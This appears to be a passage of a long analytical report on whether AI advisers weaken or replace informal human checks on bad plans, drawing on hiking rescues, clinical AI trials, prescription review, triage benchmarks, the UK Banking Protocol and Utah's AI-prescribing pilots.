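The superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming told Peterson that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information had risen "from zero to 26%" in a year. Yet Meyers expected an average year for rescues on Shasta, where his office handles about a dozen a year. Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls in 2026 when Peterson's article appeared on 23 October, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024.

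Peterson says the Wyoming calls have gone down, but that compares about ten months of calls with a full year. At the same rate, the year would end with about 386 calls, well below 2025 but slightly above 2024. Calls don't come evenly through the year, so the final figure could easily be higher or lower.

These figures are reasonable evidence against a very large effect. If 26% of hikers planned with AI and this tripled their chance of needing rescue, total rescues would rise by about half, from 12 to 18 a year on Shasta and from 377 to more than 570 in Wyoming. People would have noticed a rise that large unless something else had cut rescues sharply.

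A smaller effect could go unnoticed. If AI raised its users' risk by half, the total would rise by 13%. That would be one or two extra rescues a year on Shasta and about 50 extra calls in Wyoming, where the total rose by 89 between 2024 and 2025 anyway. The 26% may also overstate how many people plan routes with AI, since travel information includes hotels and restaurants.

### The latest in a line of tools

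Some experienced rescuers told Peterson that chatbots are only the latest tool to get people into trouble in new ways. About a decade ago, hikers began choosing destinations from Instagram, sometimes with deadly results. Before that, they relied too much on Google Maps or having a phone signal.

After helping a party down from a mountain near Vancouver in April 2025, the Lions Bay rescue team said that "AI tools like ChatGPT and Google Maps" weren't always the best for navigating there (Squamish Reporter, 2025). Masiar, an interviewee in The Narwhal, recommends AllTrails for maps, but many rescue teams had concerns about a feature the company added, according to the article. Masiar also suggests that people attempting a hard trail for the first time hire a guide.

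If these rescuers are right, many of the people who now ask a chatbot would previously have followed an Instagram post or a line on a map without asking a ranger. In that case, the chatbot has replaced another poor source of advice, and as many people see the plan as before. But the earlier tools may already have reduced that number. People who could look up a trail on a phone had less need to ask at the village shop, so chatbots may be continuing a decline that began fifteen years ago. The rescuers' experience fits both explanations.

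Meyers told the Chronicle that 2026 was the first year with "some AI fallout". He also told Peterson that it remains to be seen whether more AI use will lead to more rescues.

### Why the totals can't settle it

The number of rescues can stay steady even when informal checks change a lot. The table uses the invented example from the first section, in which four contacts stop about 48% of bad plans and one contact stops 15%.

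| Situation | Trips | Bad plans | Share of bad plans that someone stops | Trips that end badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 10,000 | 10% | 48% | About 520 |
| Better plans, fewer contacts | 10,000 | 6.1% | 15% | About 520 |
| Same plans, fewer contacts, fewer visitors | 6,100 | 10% | 15% | About 520 |

A rescue team would see the same total in all three situations. In the second, chatbots have improved plans just enough to make up for the lost checks. In the third, hikers are much less safe than before, but a poor season hides it. Jim Moss, a lawyer and rescue volunteer in Colorado, told Peterson that the media have spent two decades encouraging people to go outdoors, and that more people now do. Rescues would rise for that reason even if nobody used AI. Weather and phone coverage also vary from year to year.

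Successful checks rarely leave a record. Fishing crews tried to call the Royal Majesty before it ran aground, and investigators learned of the calls only because of the grounding. If an officer had answered and changed course, the crews might have told the story in port, but no agency would have written a report about it. Accident records therefore contain mostly failed checks, which makes informal checks look weak however often they work.

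AI cases also attract more attention than others. The Crown Mountain rescue made news across Canada and the United States because of Claude. The Squamish Reporter article that included the Lions Bay warning also mentions hikers stranded without mountaineering gear on steep snow near the top of Brunswick Mountain, one of whom went missing. That incident sounds at least as dangerous, but the article doesn't link it to a chatbot, and it got much less attention. Reporters will also find more AI cases if they ask rescued hikers whether they used AI.

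Lin and colleagues saw similar problems in reports of satnav incidents. Newspapers tend to favour deadly accidents, which would make satnav incidents look more lethal than they are. But if a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to report that the satnav was involved, which would make them look less lethal. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

Public databases repeat the errors of the news they draw on and can add their own. The OECD's entry *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* has a machine-written summary that puts the number of tourists in the thousands, while the Romanian headlines give hundreds. Another entry, *Google Maps AI Error Endangers Hiker on Mount Fromme* (2023), counts a nonexistent trail as an AI incident because Google Maps uses AI. By that standard, most satnav accidents of the past decade might qualify, and chatbots would look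 like a much smaller part of the problem.

### Records that would help

Lin and colleagues published their 158 stories along with the codes, so someone could reread the stories and note who else was in the car, what signs the driver passed and whether anybody objected. This would take two people a few weeks. It would show which of the four steps fails most often in cases that reach the news, but not how often checks succeed.

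Rescue teams could ask everyone they help, whether or not AI seems to be involved, a few questions: how they planned the trip, whom they told about it, and whether anyone raised a doubt. Park staff could ask hikers who return safely the same questions. If 26% of all hikers had planned with AI, about 81 of Wyoming's 312 calls would involve AI even if it made no difference to safety, give or take about 15 by chance. If 120 calls involved AI, the difference would be worth investigating. Shasta's dozen rescues a year are too few for such a comparison. The survey would also have to ask about experience, because beginners may be more likely both to use AI and to need rescue.

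Ranger stations could count how many people call or stop by before a trip, relative to the number of visitors, as the Baltimore hospital did with doctors' visits to radiologists. A fall in that rate as AI use rose would be better evidence that visitors were losing contact with rangers than any count of rescues. It wouldn't prove that chatbots were the cause, because a good website can also make a call unnecessary.

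Successful checks are harder to count. Lin and colleagues suggest asking the public to report satnav incidents that never make the news, and point to aviation, where a similar approach to technology failures has worked. Rangers and guides could also report the bad plans they correct, whether the plan came from a chatbot, a guidebook or a friend. Each report would need only where the plan came from, how the ranger came to see it, what was wrong with it and whether the hiker changed it. Suppose rangers on one mountain corrected 30 dangerous plans in a season and 12 others ended in a rescue. The rangers would have stopped about 70% of the known bad plans. The true share would be lower, because some hikers with bad plans get home without being rescued and never tell anyone.

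## Whether a machine can do the checking instead

Unlike a human onlooker, software in a clinic can go through every record at any hour and interrupt without embarrassment. If it also detected errors reliably and people acted on its warnings, losing a few onlookers might not matter much. The best evidence that a machine can take over checking comes from breast screening in Sweden.

### One radiologist and a machine

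In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

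Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, without producing more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that these cancers would not be much more common with AI. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. This matters because breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University points out.

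The gap between 80.5% and 73.8% probably makes the improvement look bigger than it was. A rough calculation from the trial's rates suggests that radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found later, or in some women perhaps never. Finding a cancer early can still save a life, and no result in the trial suggests that women were worse off with one radiologist and a machine.

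However, the AI replaced part of a formal check. The screening programme sends every mammogram to be read, so the check doesn't depend on someone overhearing a problem. The software gets the same image as the radiologist it replaces, and at least one radiologist still looks at it. A hiker's plan doesn't pass through any such programme, so even a machine that is excellent at spotting bad plans may never receive it.

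### A second opinion at every visit

A tool in Kenya works more like an onlooker, because it follows a visit and interrupts if something looks wrong. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most of the patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record so far whenever a clinician finishes a part of it. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert pops up and must be acknowledged before the clinician can go on, but the clinician can still leave the plan as it is.

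*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic had an AI decision-support tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool still had treatment errors, compared with about 57% without it. OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI employees helped write it.

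At first, the tool's alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same share as colleagues whose computers ran the tool without showing its alerts. Among those who saw the alerts, the share fell to about 20% after Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers.

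A green tick didn't reliably mean the treatment was correct either. The doctors on the panel found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was green.

A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians, again with the tool assigned at random. Treatment failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms didn't clear up, in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. The adjustment matters because the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics.

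So the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. One of the researchers estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. In terms of the four steps, the machine reliably read the record and issued warnings, but the plan-holder often didn't heed them.

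### Doctors who had examined the patient

In both Penda studies, reviewers judged the quality of care from the notes and never met the patients. A note can improve while the care it describes stays much the same. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested for this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

A community health worker first saw each of 660 patients and drafted a plan, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. Next, a doctor examined and treated the same patient. The doctor later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. (A software error spoiled the early ratings, so the comparison covers about 450 patients.)

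The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were only about one percentage point better, a difference that could be due to chance.

University doctors judged 59 of these cases from the written records. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors who had examined the same patients found a drop of about four points, which could again be chance. The university doctors may have been right, since they had more training and much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, for whom the benefits of treatment come years later. But the difference between the two groups is a good reason to be careful with the error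 reductions at Penda, which were also judged from written notes.

A machine that reads notes has only what someone noticed and wrote down, so it can miss that a child is unusually limp when an onlooker in the room could see it. But missing information was only part of the problem in Kano. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but that closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

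The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

One of the successes at Penda also depended on what was in the record. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened to it and heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told Michigan Public that she would have missed it on any other day. The tool could flag the heart rate because someone had measured the boy's pulse and entered it, and a person still had to listen to his heart to detect the sound.

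### Checking prescriptions

Machines are better suited to checking prescriptions, because much of the information a checker needs is written on them. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two junior pharmacists check 213 past prescriptions from a Chinese hospital, with and without AI. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions faulty. The junior pharmacists found 34 of these without AI and 61 with AI, which also cut their checking time by about half.

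By itself, the AI flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions and 15 sound ones. When the pharmacists made the final decision, they marked only five sound prescriptions as faulty but missed one of the 62. That is a good result for a person and a machine working together, but the test covers only part of a pharmacist's job. Most of the faults were drugs that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis, and none was a serious interaction between drugs. The test also involved only two pharmacists, both with no more than two years' experience.

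*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports less impressive results from a broader test, which used 91 errors in written cases from 16 specialties. Pharmacists working with AI did better than pharmacists or AI alone, but were only 61% accurate.

Other systems try to prevent errors in the directions that patients read, such as "take one tablet daily". Amazon Pharmacy tested one called MEDIC, which turns a doctor's instructions into directions for the patient. Stanford's *AI 'copilot' reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025) reports that MEDIC reduced near misses (errors that someone catches before the directions reach the patient) by about 33%.

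Fewer near misses could mean that there were fewer errors to catch, or that people caught a smaller share of them. Mohsen Bayati, a Stanford professor who helped develop MEDIC, treats near misses as a stand-in for errors. That is probably reasonable here, because pharmacists who reviewed directions from several language models found the fewest errors in MEDIC's. But a hospital that counts only near misses could conclude that it had become safer when its checks had become weaker. Daniel Tawfik, a Stanford paediatrician who worked with Bayati, thinks pharmacists are still needed because they may catch important things that an AI can't.

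### Chatbots and emergencies

When members of the public check a plan with a chatbot, they have to supply the facts without knowing which ones matter. Many people use chatbots this way for health decisions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients, cites a survey in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was that they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

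In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to list possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some worked with one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

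| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots were no better than those without at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Much of the problem arose in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message omitted important information. A relevant condition came up in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, and even then people often left it out of their final answer.

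The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The experiment tested models that are now old, and newer chatbots may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario rather than feeling ill.

A test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, seemed to show that the model was at fault. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test as the product's first independent safety evaluation. According to *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home.

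But in that test, the model had to choose one of four letters and was told not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested five other models on 17 cases of their own. The models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% when they got messages written like a patient's and could answer freely. The difference was much bigger for one asthma emergency. Three models picked the right letter in at most 24% of trials, but always recommended emergency care when they could answer in their own words.

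The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot would fail someone in an emergency. About 30% of the free answers were still wrong, though, so this isn't evidence that chatbots are safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they used AI models to grade the answers. Researchers who knew the diagnosis wrote the messages, so the messages may have been more informative than a frightened person's.

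### Local knowledge and a reason to interrupt

An onlooker often has local knowledge. In one conversation in the British experiment, a model recommended part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Penda put Kenyan treatment guidelines into its tool's instructions and, after clinicians complained, stopped the tool from asking for tests the clinics couldn't do.

Someone has to keep such knowledge up to date. A chatbot can warn a hiker about a landslide only if somebody has recorded it where the chatbot will search, but a hotel clerk may have heard about it from the bus driver that morning.

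A machine checker also has to interrupt without being asked. The first version of Penda's tool gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. People who don't suspect an error have little reason to click. The next version ran automatically, but Penda had to decide when it should interrupt. In early tests, the tool interrupted only when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the check earlier.

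Penda also had to limit how often the tool interrupted clinicians. At first the tool showed red alerts for gaps in patients' histories that were real but too common to fix in a busy clinic. Clinicians who get too many alerts may start to ignore them, as the staff in San Francisco did before the 39-pill overdose.

A chatbot on a phone can't follow a plan in this way unless its user keeps telling it what is happening, but it can ask questions. *CARE-Bench* argues that the best response to a vague symptom may be a question and a brief safety warning rather than a long answer. Someone who skipped a meal and soon recovered may need only simple advice, but someone with weakness on one side of the body needs emergency help. A question might also have helped the man who swapped table salt for bromide.

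### When two checkers make the same mistake

Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of bad plans. If their misses are independent, both miss the same plan only 4% of the time. If they always miss the same plans, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share m, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for identical ones. If r is 0.5, the two together miss 12%. A worse checker can then be the better choice. Someone who misses half of all bad plans, but independently of the first checker, would bring the joint figure down to 10%.

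*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks from three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

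The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the r in the formula. But it matters to anyone who treats agreement between two chatbots as confirmation. On those questions, the second chatbot would have repeated the first one's mistake more often than it would have given a different answer.

It's also hard to know in advance which model will make a good second checker. In the exam version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer in 21 of 25 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 25, while two Claude models made no mistakes. A user who checked GPT's wrong answer with Gemini would have got the same bad advice, but checking with Claude would have revealed the error. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's prompts for its asthma case, GPT-5.2 was right on all 16 versions and Claude Opus on only seven.

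People and machines may complement each other better than two machines do. The AI that Liu and colleagues tested flagged all 28 faulty prescriptions that the junior pharmacists had missed without it. Something similar may have helped in the Swedish trial if the software's misses differ from a radiologist's, but that's a guess. The advantage shrinks if people see the machine's result first and then look less carefully.

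### People who had nobody to ask

Many people never had an expert nearby to catch their mistakes. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without specialists for backup. Ana Helena Ulbrich, a hospital pharmacist in southern Brazil, was responsible for more than 800 patients and could review only a fraction of them each day.

Ulbrich and her brother, a data scientist, founded NoHarm, a nonprofit whose software now reviews about 5 million prescriptions a month. *First, Do NoHarm* (Taylor, 2026) explains that the software learns from a year of a hospital's past prescriptions and flags unusual ones, such as 5,000 milligrams of paracetamol instead of 500. A pharmacy technician who stops halfway through pouring out 39 pills is similarly reacting to something unusual. But the software may accept a hospital's habitual mistakes, since those wouldn't look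 unusual.

NoHarm, which checks prescriptions for errors, is free for Brazil's public health system, which serves about three-quarters of the population. In one hospital, errors reportedly fell from 13% of prescriptions to 0.3% with the software, but Taylor relies mainly on its founders and users, and the article describes no controlled comparison. Even if the real improvement is much smaller, a riverside town in the Amazon may have no pharmacist, so the software would not replace a human check there.

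The same machine can help one person and leave another worse off. Suppose it stops 30% of bad plans, independently of the human contacts. The table uses the invented example from the first section, in which one plan in ten is bad and each human contact stops 15% of the bad ones.

| Who checks the plan | Share of bad plans stopped | Plans that end badly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10% |
| The machine alone | 30% | 7% |
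| Four contacts | 48% | 5.2% |
| One contact and the machine | About 40% | 6% |
| Four contacts and the machine | 63% | 3.7% |

The machine helps someone with nobody to ask a lot, and it also helps someone with four contacts, but only if they keep talking to those contacts. If they lose three of the four, the machine would have to stop about 39% of bad plans to make up for the loss.

The studies in Kano and Britain show that even people without expert help don't automatically benefit from AI advice. The health workers in Kano resemble those who treat patients without a doctor in understaffed public clinics, and the model's feedback barely improved their plans overall. The share of plans likely to do severe harm fell by about one percentage point, which was the most encouraging result but could be chance. In Britain, people did no better with a chatbot than with an internet search, and almost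 anyone who can use a chatbot can already search the internet.

A machine that costs a few cents per patient could be worthwhile even if it prevents only an occasional disaster, but it would be a poor reason not to hire a doctor where one is available. Abaluck and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved both the quality of care and patients' health. Neither the Kano study nor the Penda trial has shown that a machine improves both.

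## How deployment can keep people able to intervene

When an organisation starts using an AI adviser, it also decides, often unintentionally, who will see its plans. A hospital can send an AI's output straight to the patient or to a pharmacist first. It can show a doctor the AI's answer before or after the doctor has formed an opinion. Most such choices protect only one or two of the four steps in an informal check (seeing the plan, noticing the fault, speaking up and being heeded), and some protect one step but weaken another.

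### Letting someone see the plan

The simplest measure is to let colleagues see what someone asks an AI. In the experiment by Chow and colleagues, people who had used AI in a shared workspace were nearly as willing to consult a colleague as people who hadn't used AI. Colleagues may also come across a bad plan in the workspace without being asked. But people can move their awkward questions to a private account, and many will, since part of the appeal of asking a machine is that nobody is watching. In a big workspace, everyone may also assume that someone else is reading the questions.

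A stronger measure is to have a person check the plan before anyone acts on it. Climbers on Denali in Alaska normally have to register 60 days ahead and meet a ranger for a briefing before they set off. On Mount Shasta, climbers fill in their own permits at the trailhead, so three novices can start up the mountain without anyone asking how much water they have. No park could staff briefings for every day hike.

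An AI adviser can also send its user to a particular person. A chatbot that gives the phone number of the local ranger station and suggests asking about the turnaround time is more useful than one that recommends "consulting local experts". But the user still has to call, and nobody seems to have tested how many hikers or patients follow such a referral from a chatbot. A chatbot company could find out fairly easily by giving a random half of its users a name and number and having the ranger station ask callers how they heard of it.

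The adviser can avoid this problem by handing over the case itself, rather than relying on the patient to phone. Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions in Utah, refers a case to a doctor when it finds a complication or a need for new lab work. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it referred 28% of cases in the first five months. The doctors thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate and the other 31% were overly cautious, so some took up a doctor's time unnecessarily.

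### Helping people notice

People are less likely to accept an AI's mistake if they have to think before they see its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who chose which ingredients to swap to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice first, and others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. Overall, people accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that follows its users' preferences will probably remove those designs.

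In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tried the same idea with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a reading first didn't lengthen the task. But when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them rely less on both the AI and other people. A hospital that adopts this design should therefore send disagreements to a colleague automatically.

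A second checker can use the same method. If the system had required the nurse in San Francisco to enter the boy's usual dose before it showed the new one, she would have seen the two doses, 1 pill and 39 pills, side by side.

Practising without the tool can preserve a skill, provided that people practise the right one. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well. Many had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display and recognising instrument failures, which are the kind of skills people need to catch a bad plan. Practising on real patients also carries a risk, because a doctor who works without AI for a day may miss growths that it would have marked. Practising on old cases with known answers avoids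 this risk and lets doctors see what they missed.

Checkers also need time. European rules normally limit airport staff to about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, and at many airports software inserts pictures of weapons into the images to test whether staff are paying attention. An employer can set similar time limits for anyone assigned to check. It can support informal checks only by leaving people some slack, so that a clerk with a doubt has time to make a phone call. Managers tend to see slack as waste, and there seems to be no trial that measures how many errors it helps people catch.

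### Speaking up and being heeded

In 1978 a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. The crew had mentioned the fuel, but not insistently. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended training junior crew to be more assertive and captains to involve others more in managing the flight. Airlines combined the two in what became crew resource management, which treats a captain who doesn't listen as part of the problem.

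Hospitals later borrowed the method. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) covers 108 American veterans' hospitals. Surgical teams learned to challenge each other and to hold briefings before operations, and received about a year of coaching after the training. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had done the training and by 7% in the 34 that hadn't yet. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the better-run ones may have trained first.

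Raemer and colleagues tested a shorter course in a randomised trial, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). They gave some of 71 practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up, then put all of them through a simulated operation with several reasons to object. Those who had taken the workshop were no more likely to speak up. The workshop trained only the person with the objection, whereas the veterans' hospitals trained the whole team, including the surgeons who had to listen. That may explain the different results, though the two studies also measured very different things.

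Employers can also give people authority to halt a process. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who suspects a problem can pull a cord without having to prove it. A team leader comes to look, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem quickly. With a similar rule, the San Francisco nurse could have held the pills until someone answered one question, and wouldn't have had to worry about looking dumb. But halting a process can also delay an urgent antibiotic, and the rule fails wherever managers blame the person who pulled the cord for lost production.

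These measures work only inside an organisation, because nobody can train a hotel clerk to contradict guests or give a fisherman authority over a cruise ship.

### The Banking Protocol

British banks have turned an informal check into a formal one on a national scale. A cashier may suspect that a nervous customer withdrawing £9,000 is being scammed, but the money belongs to the customer, who may resent the question. Under the Banking Protocol, banks train branch staff to recognise a likely scam and try to prevent the withdrawal, and staff can request an immediate police response, according to UK Finance, the industry body that helped develop the scheme. Surrey Police says the signs include a customer who seems to be under pressure or coached by a criminal. Police Professional's *Rapid fraud response saves almost £25 million* dates the first pilot to London in October 2016, and all 45 of the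 UK's regional police forces later joined.

Training helps staff notice a scam, and the procedure makes it easier for them to speak up. Whether the customer heeds the warning matters less than in other informal checks, because police can stop the fraudster even if the customer doesn't believe it. But the scheme originally did nothing to make the payment visible to staff, and relied on the customer coming to the counter.

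UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a case from April 2025 in which two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters. They came to their bank branch after the roofers asked for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. An employee called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both men on suspicion of fraud. The roofers had taken the earlier payments with a chip-and-PIN machine, which doesn't check what a payment is for, and the suspected fraud was caught once the customers had to deal with a person.

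The 2018 figures in the table come from Action Fraud, then the national centre for reporting fraud, and the 2025 figures from UK Finance. The amount per call for 2025 is the total amount divided by the number of calls.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls to police | 4,240 | 12,034 |
| Fraud prevented | £38 million | £58.8 million |
| Fraud prevented per call | £8,960 | About £4,900 |
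| Arrests | 231 | 136 |

Staff made almost three times as many calls in 2025 but prevented only about 55% more fraud, before allowing for inflation, and arrests fell. They may now call about smaller sums or weaker suspicions, which isn't necessarily bad, since £4,900 is a lot for a pensioner to lose. But such calls could also produce more false alarms, and judging the scheme's drawbacks would require knowing how many calls concerned honest withdrawals. The prevented sums are uncertain too, since a customer whom the bank turns away can still pay the fraudster another way.

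The scheme is also small compared with the problem. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, more than 20 times what the scheme prevented. Much of that was card fraud and other theft that no cashier could have seen. In authorised payment fraud, criminals trick people into sending the money themselves, and 66% of it now begins online. Losses from purchase, investment and romance scams, which often start online, reached record levels.

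The people the scheme has helped are mostly older, with an average age of 71 in 2018. In 2020 banks began extending the protocol to telephone and online banking, according to Action Fraud, and by 2023 staff were also listening for warning signs when customers phoned, according to Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme* (2023). But customers who pay through an app don't speak to an employee who could notice their hesitation, and the industry's Open Banking organisation counts more than 40 million payments a month in the UK through its system alone.

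Software has to check those transfers. It can look for unusual payments or unusual behaviour in the app, and show a warning. But a criminal who can coach someone to lie to a cashier can also coach them to click past a warning. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they reasonably suspect fraud, which gives an employee time to phone the customer. The delay annoys honest customers, but it brings back the conversation that the app removed. Banks also have a financial reason to call. In the first year of reimbursement rules introduced in 2024, victims got back 88% of the losses covered.

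### Removing doctors' review in stages

A pilot in Utah is designed to reduce, in stages, how many AI prescriptions doctors check. In October 2026, Nolla Health began the one-year pilot, in which AI gives adults a first prescription for acne without an office visit. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments and can't prescribe for severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample.

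The company describes the process a little differently in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Two doctors approve each of the first prescriptions, the later reviews happen at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% of prescriptions a month, plus every case with a side effect. Nolla can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing.

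The first stage would probably detect a bad system. If doctors' true rate of agreement with the AI's decisions were 90%, the system would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement among 100 patients. If the true rate were 93%, the chance would be about 29%.

Rare problems are much harder to detect. The table shows how likely a review is to include at least one case, assuming the doctor recognises it every time.

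| How often the problem occurs | Chance of a case among 100 patients | Chance of a case among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Suppose the app later treats 1,000 people a month and doctors check 100 of them. Each month's sample would have a 10% chance of including a problem that affects one patient in a thousand. This may be good enough for acne creams, because most of the possible harm is mild and the patient can stop using the cream. Reviewing every case with a side effect also helps, if patients report them. 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that can kill with one wrong dose.

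Unlike approval beforehand, review afterwards can't stop the first tube of cream from reaching the patient, though it can shorten the harm and improve the system. The second stage therefore has an interception rate near zero, unless a pharmacist queries the prescription.

Some problems would escape even a review of every case. The app collects a questionnaire and a scan of the face from five angles. If the reviewing doctor works from the same material, the doctor can't learn that a patient misunderstood a question, or see a suspicious mole on the patient's back. A dermatologist treating the acne in person might notice the mole, and patients lose this informal check if they use the app instead of seeing a dermatologist. People who would never have got an appointment don't lose it. Nolla also hopes to leave dermatologists more time for patients at risk of skin cancer. Utah could invite a random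 sample of the app's patients for an ordinary in-person examination to find out what the app misses.

The state's earlier pilot gives some idea of what results to expect from a first stage. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has recommended renewals for 191 common drugs, and doctors have reviewed every recommendation. The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

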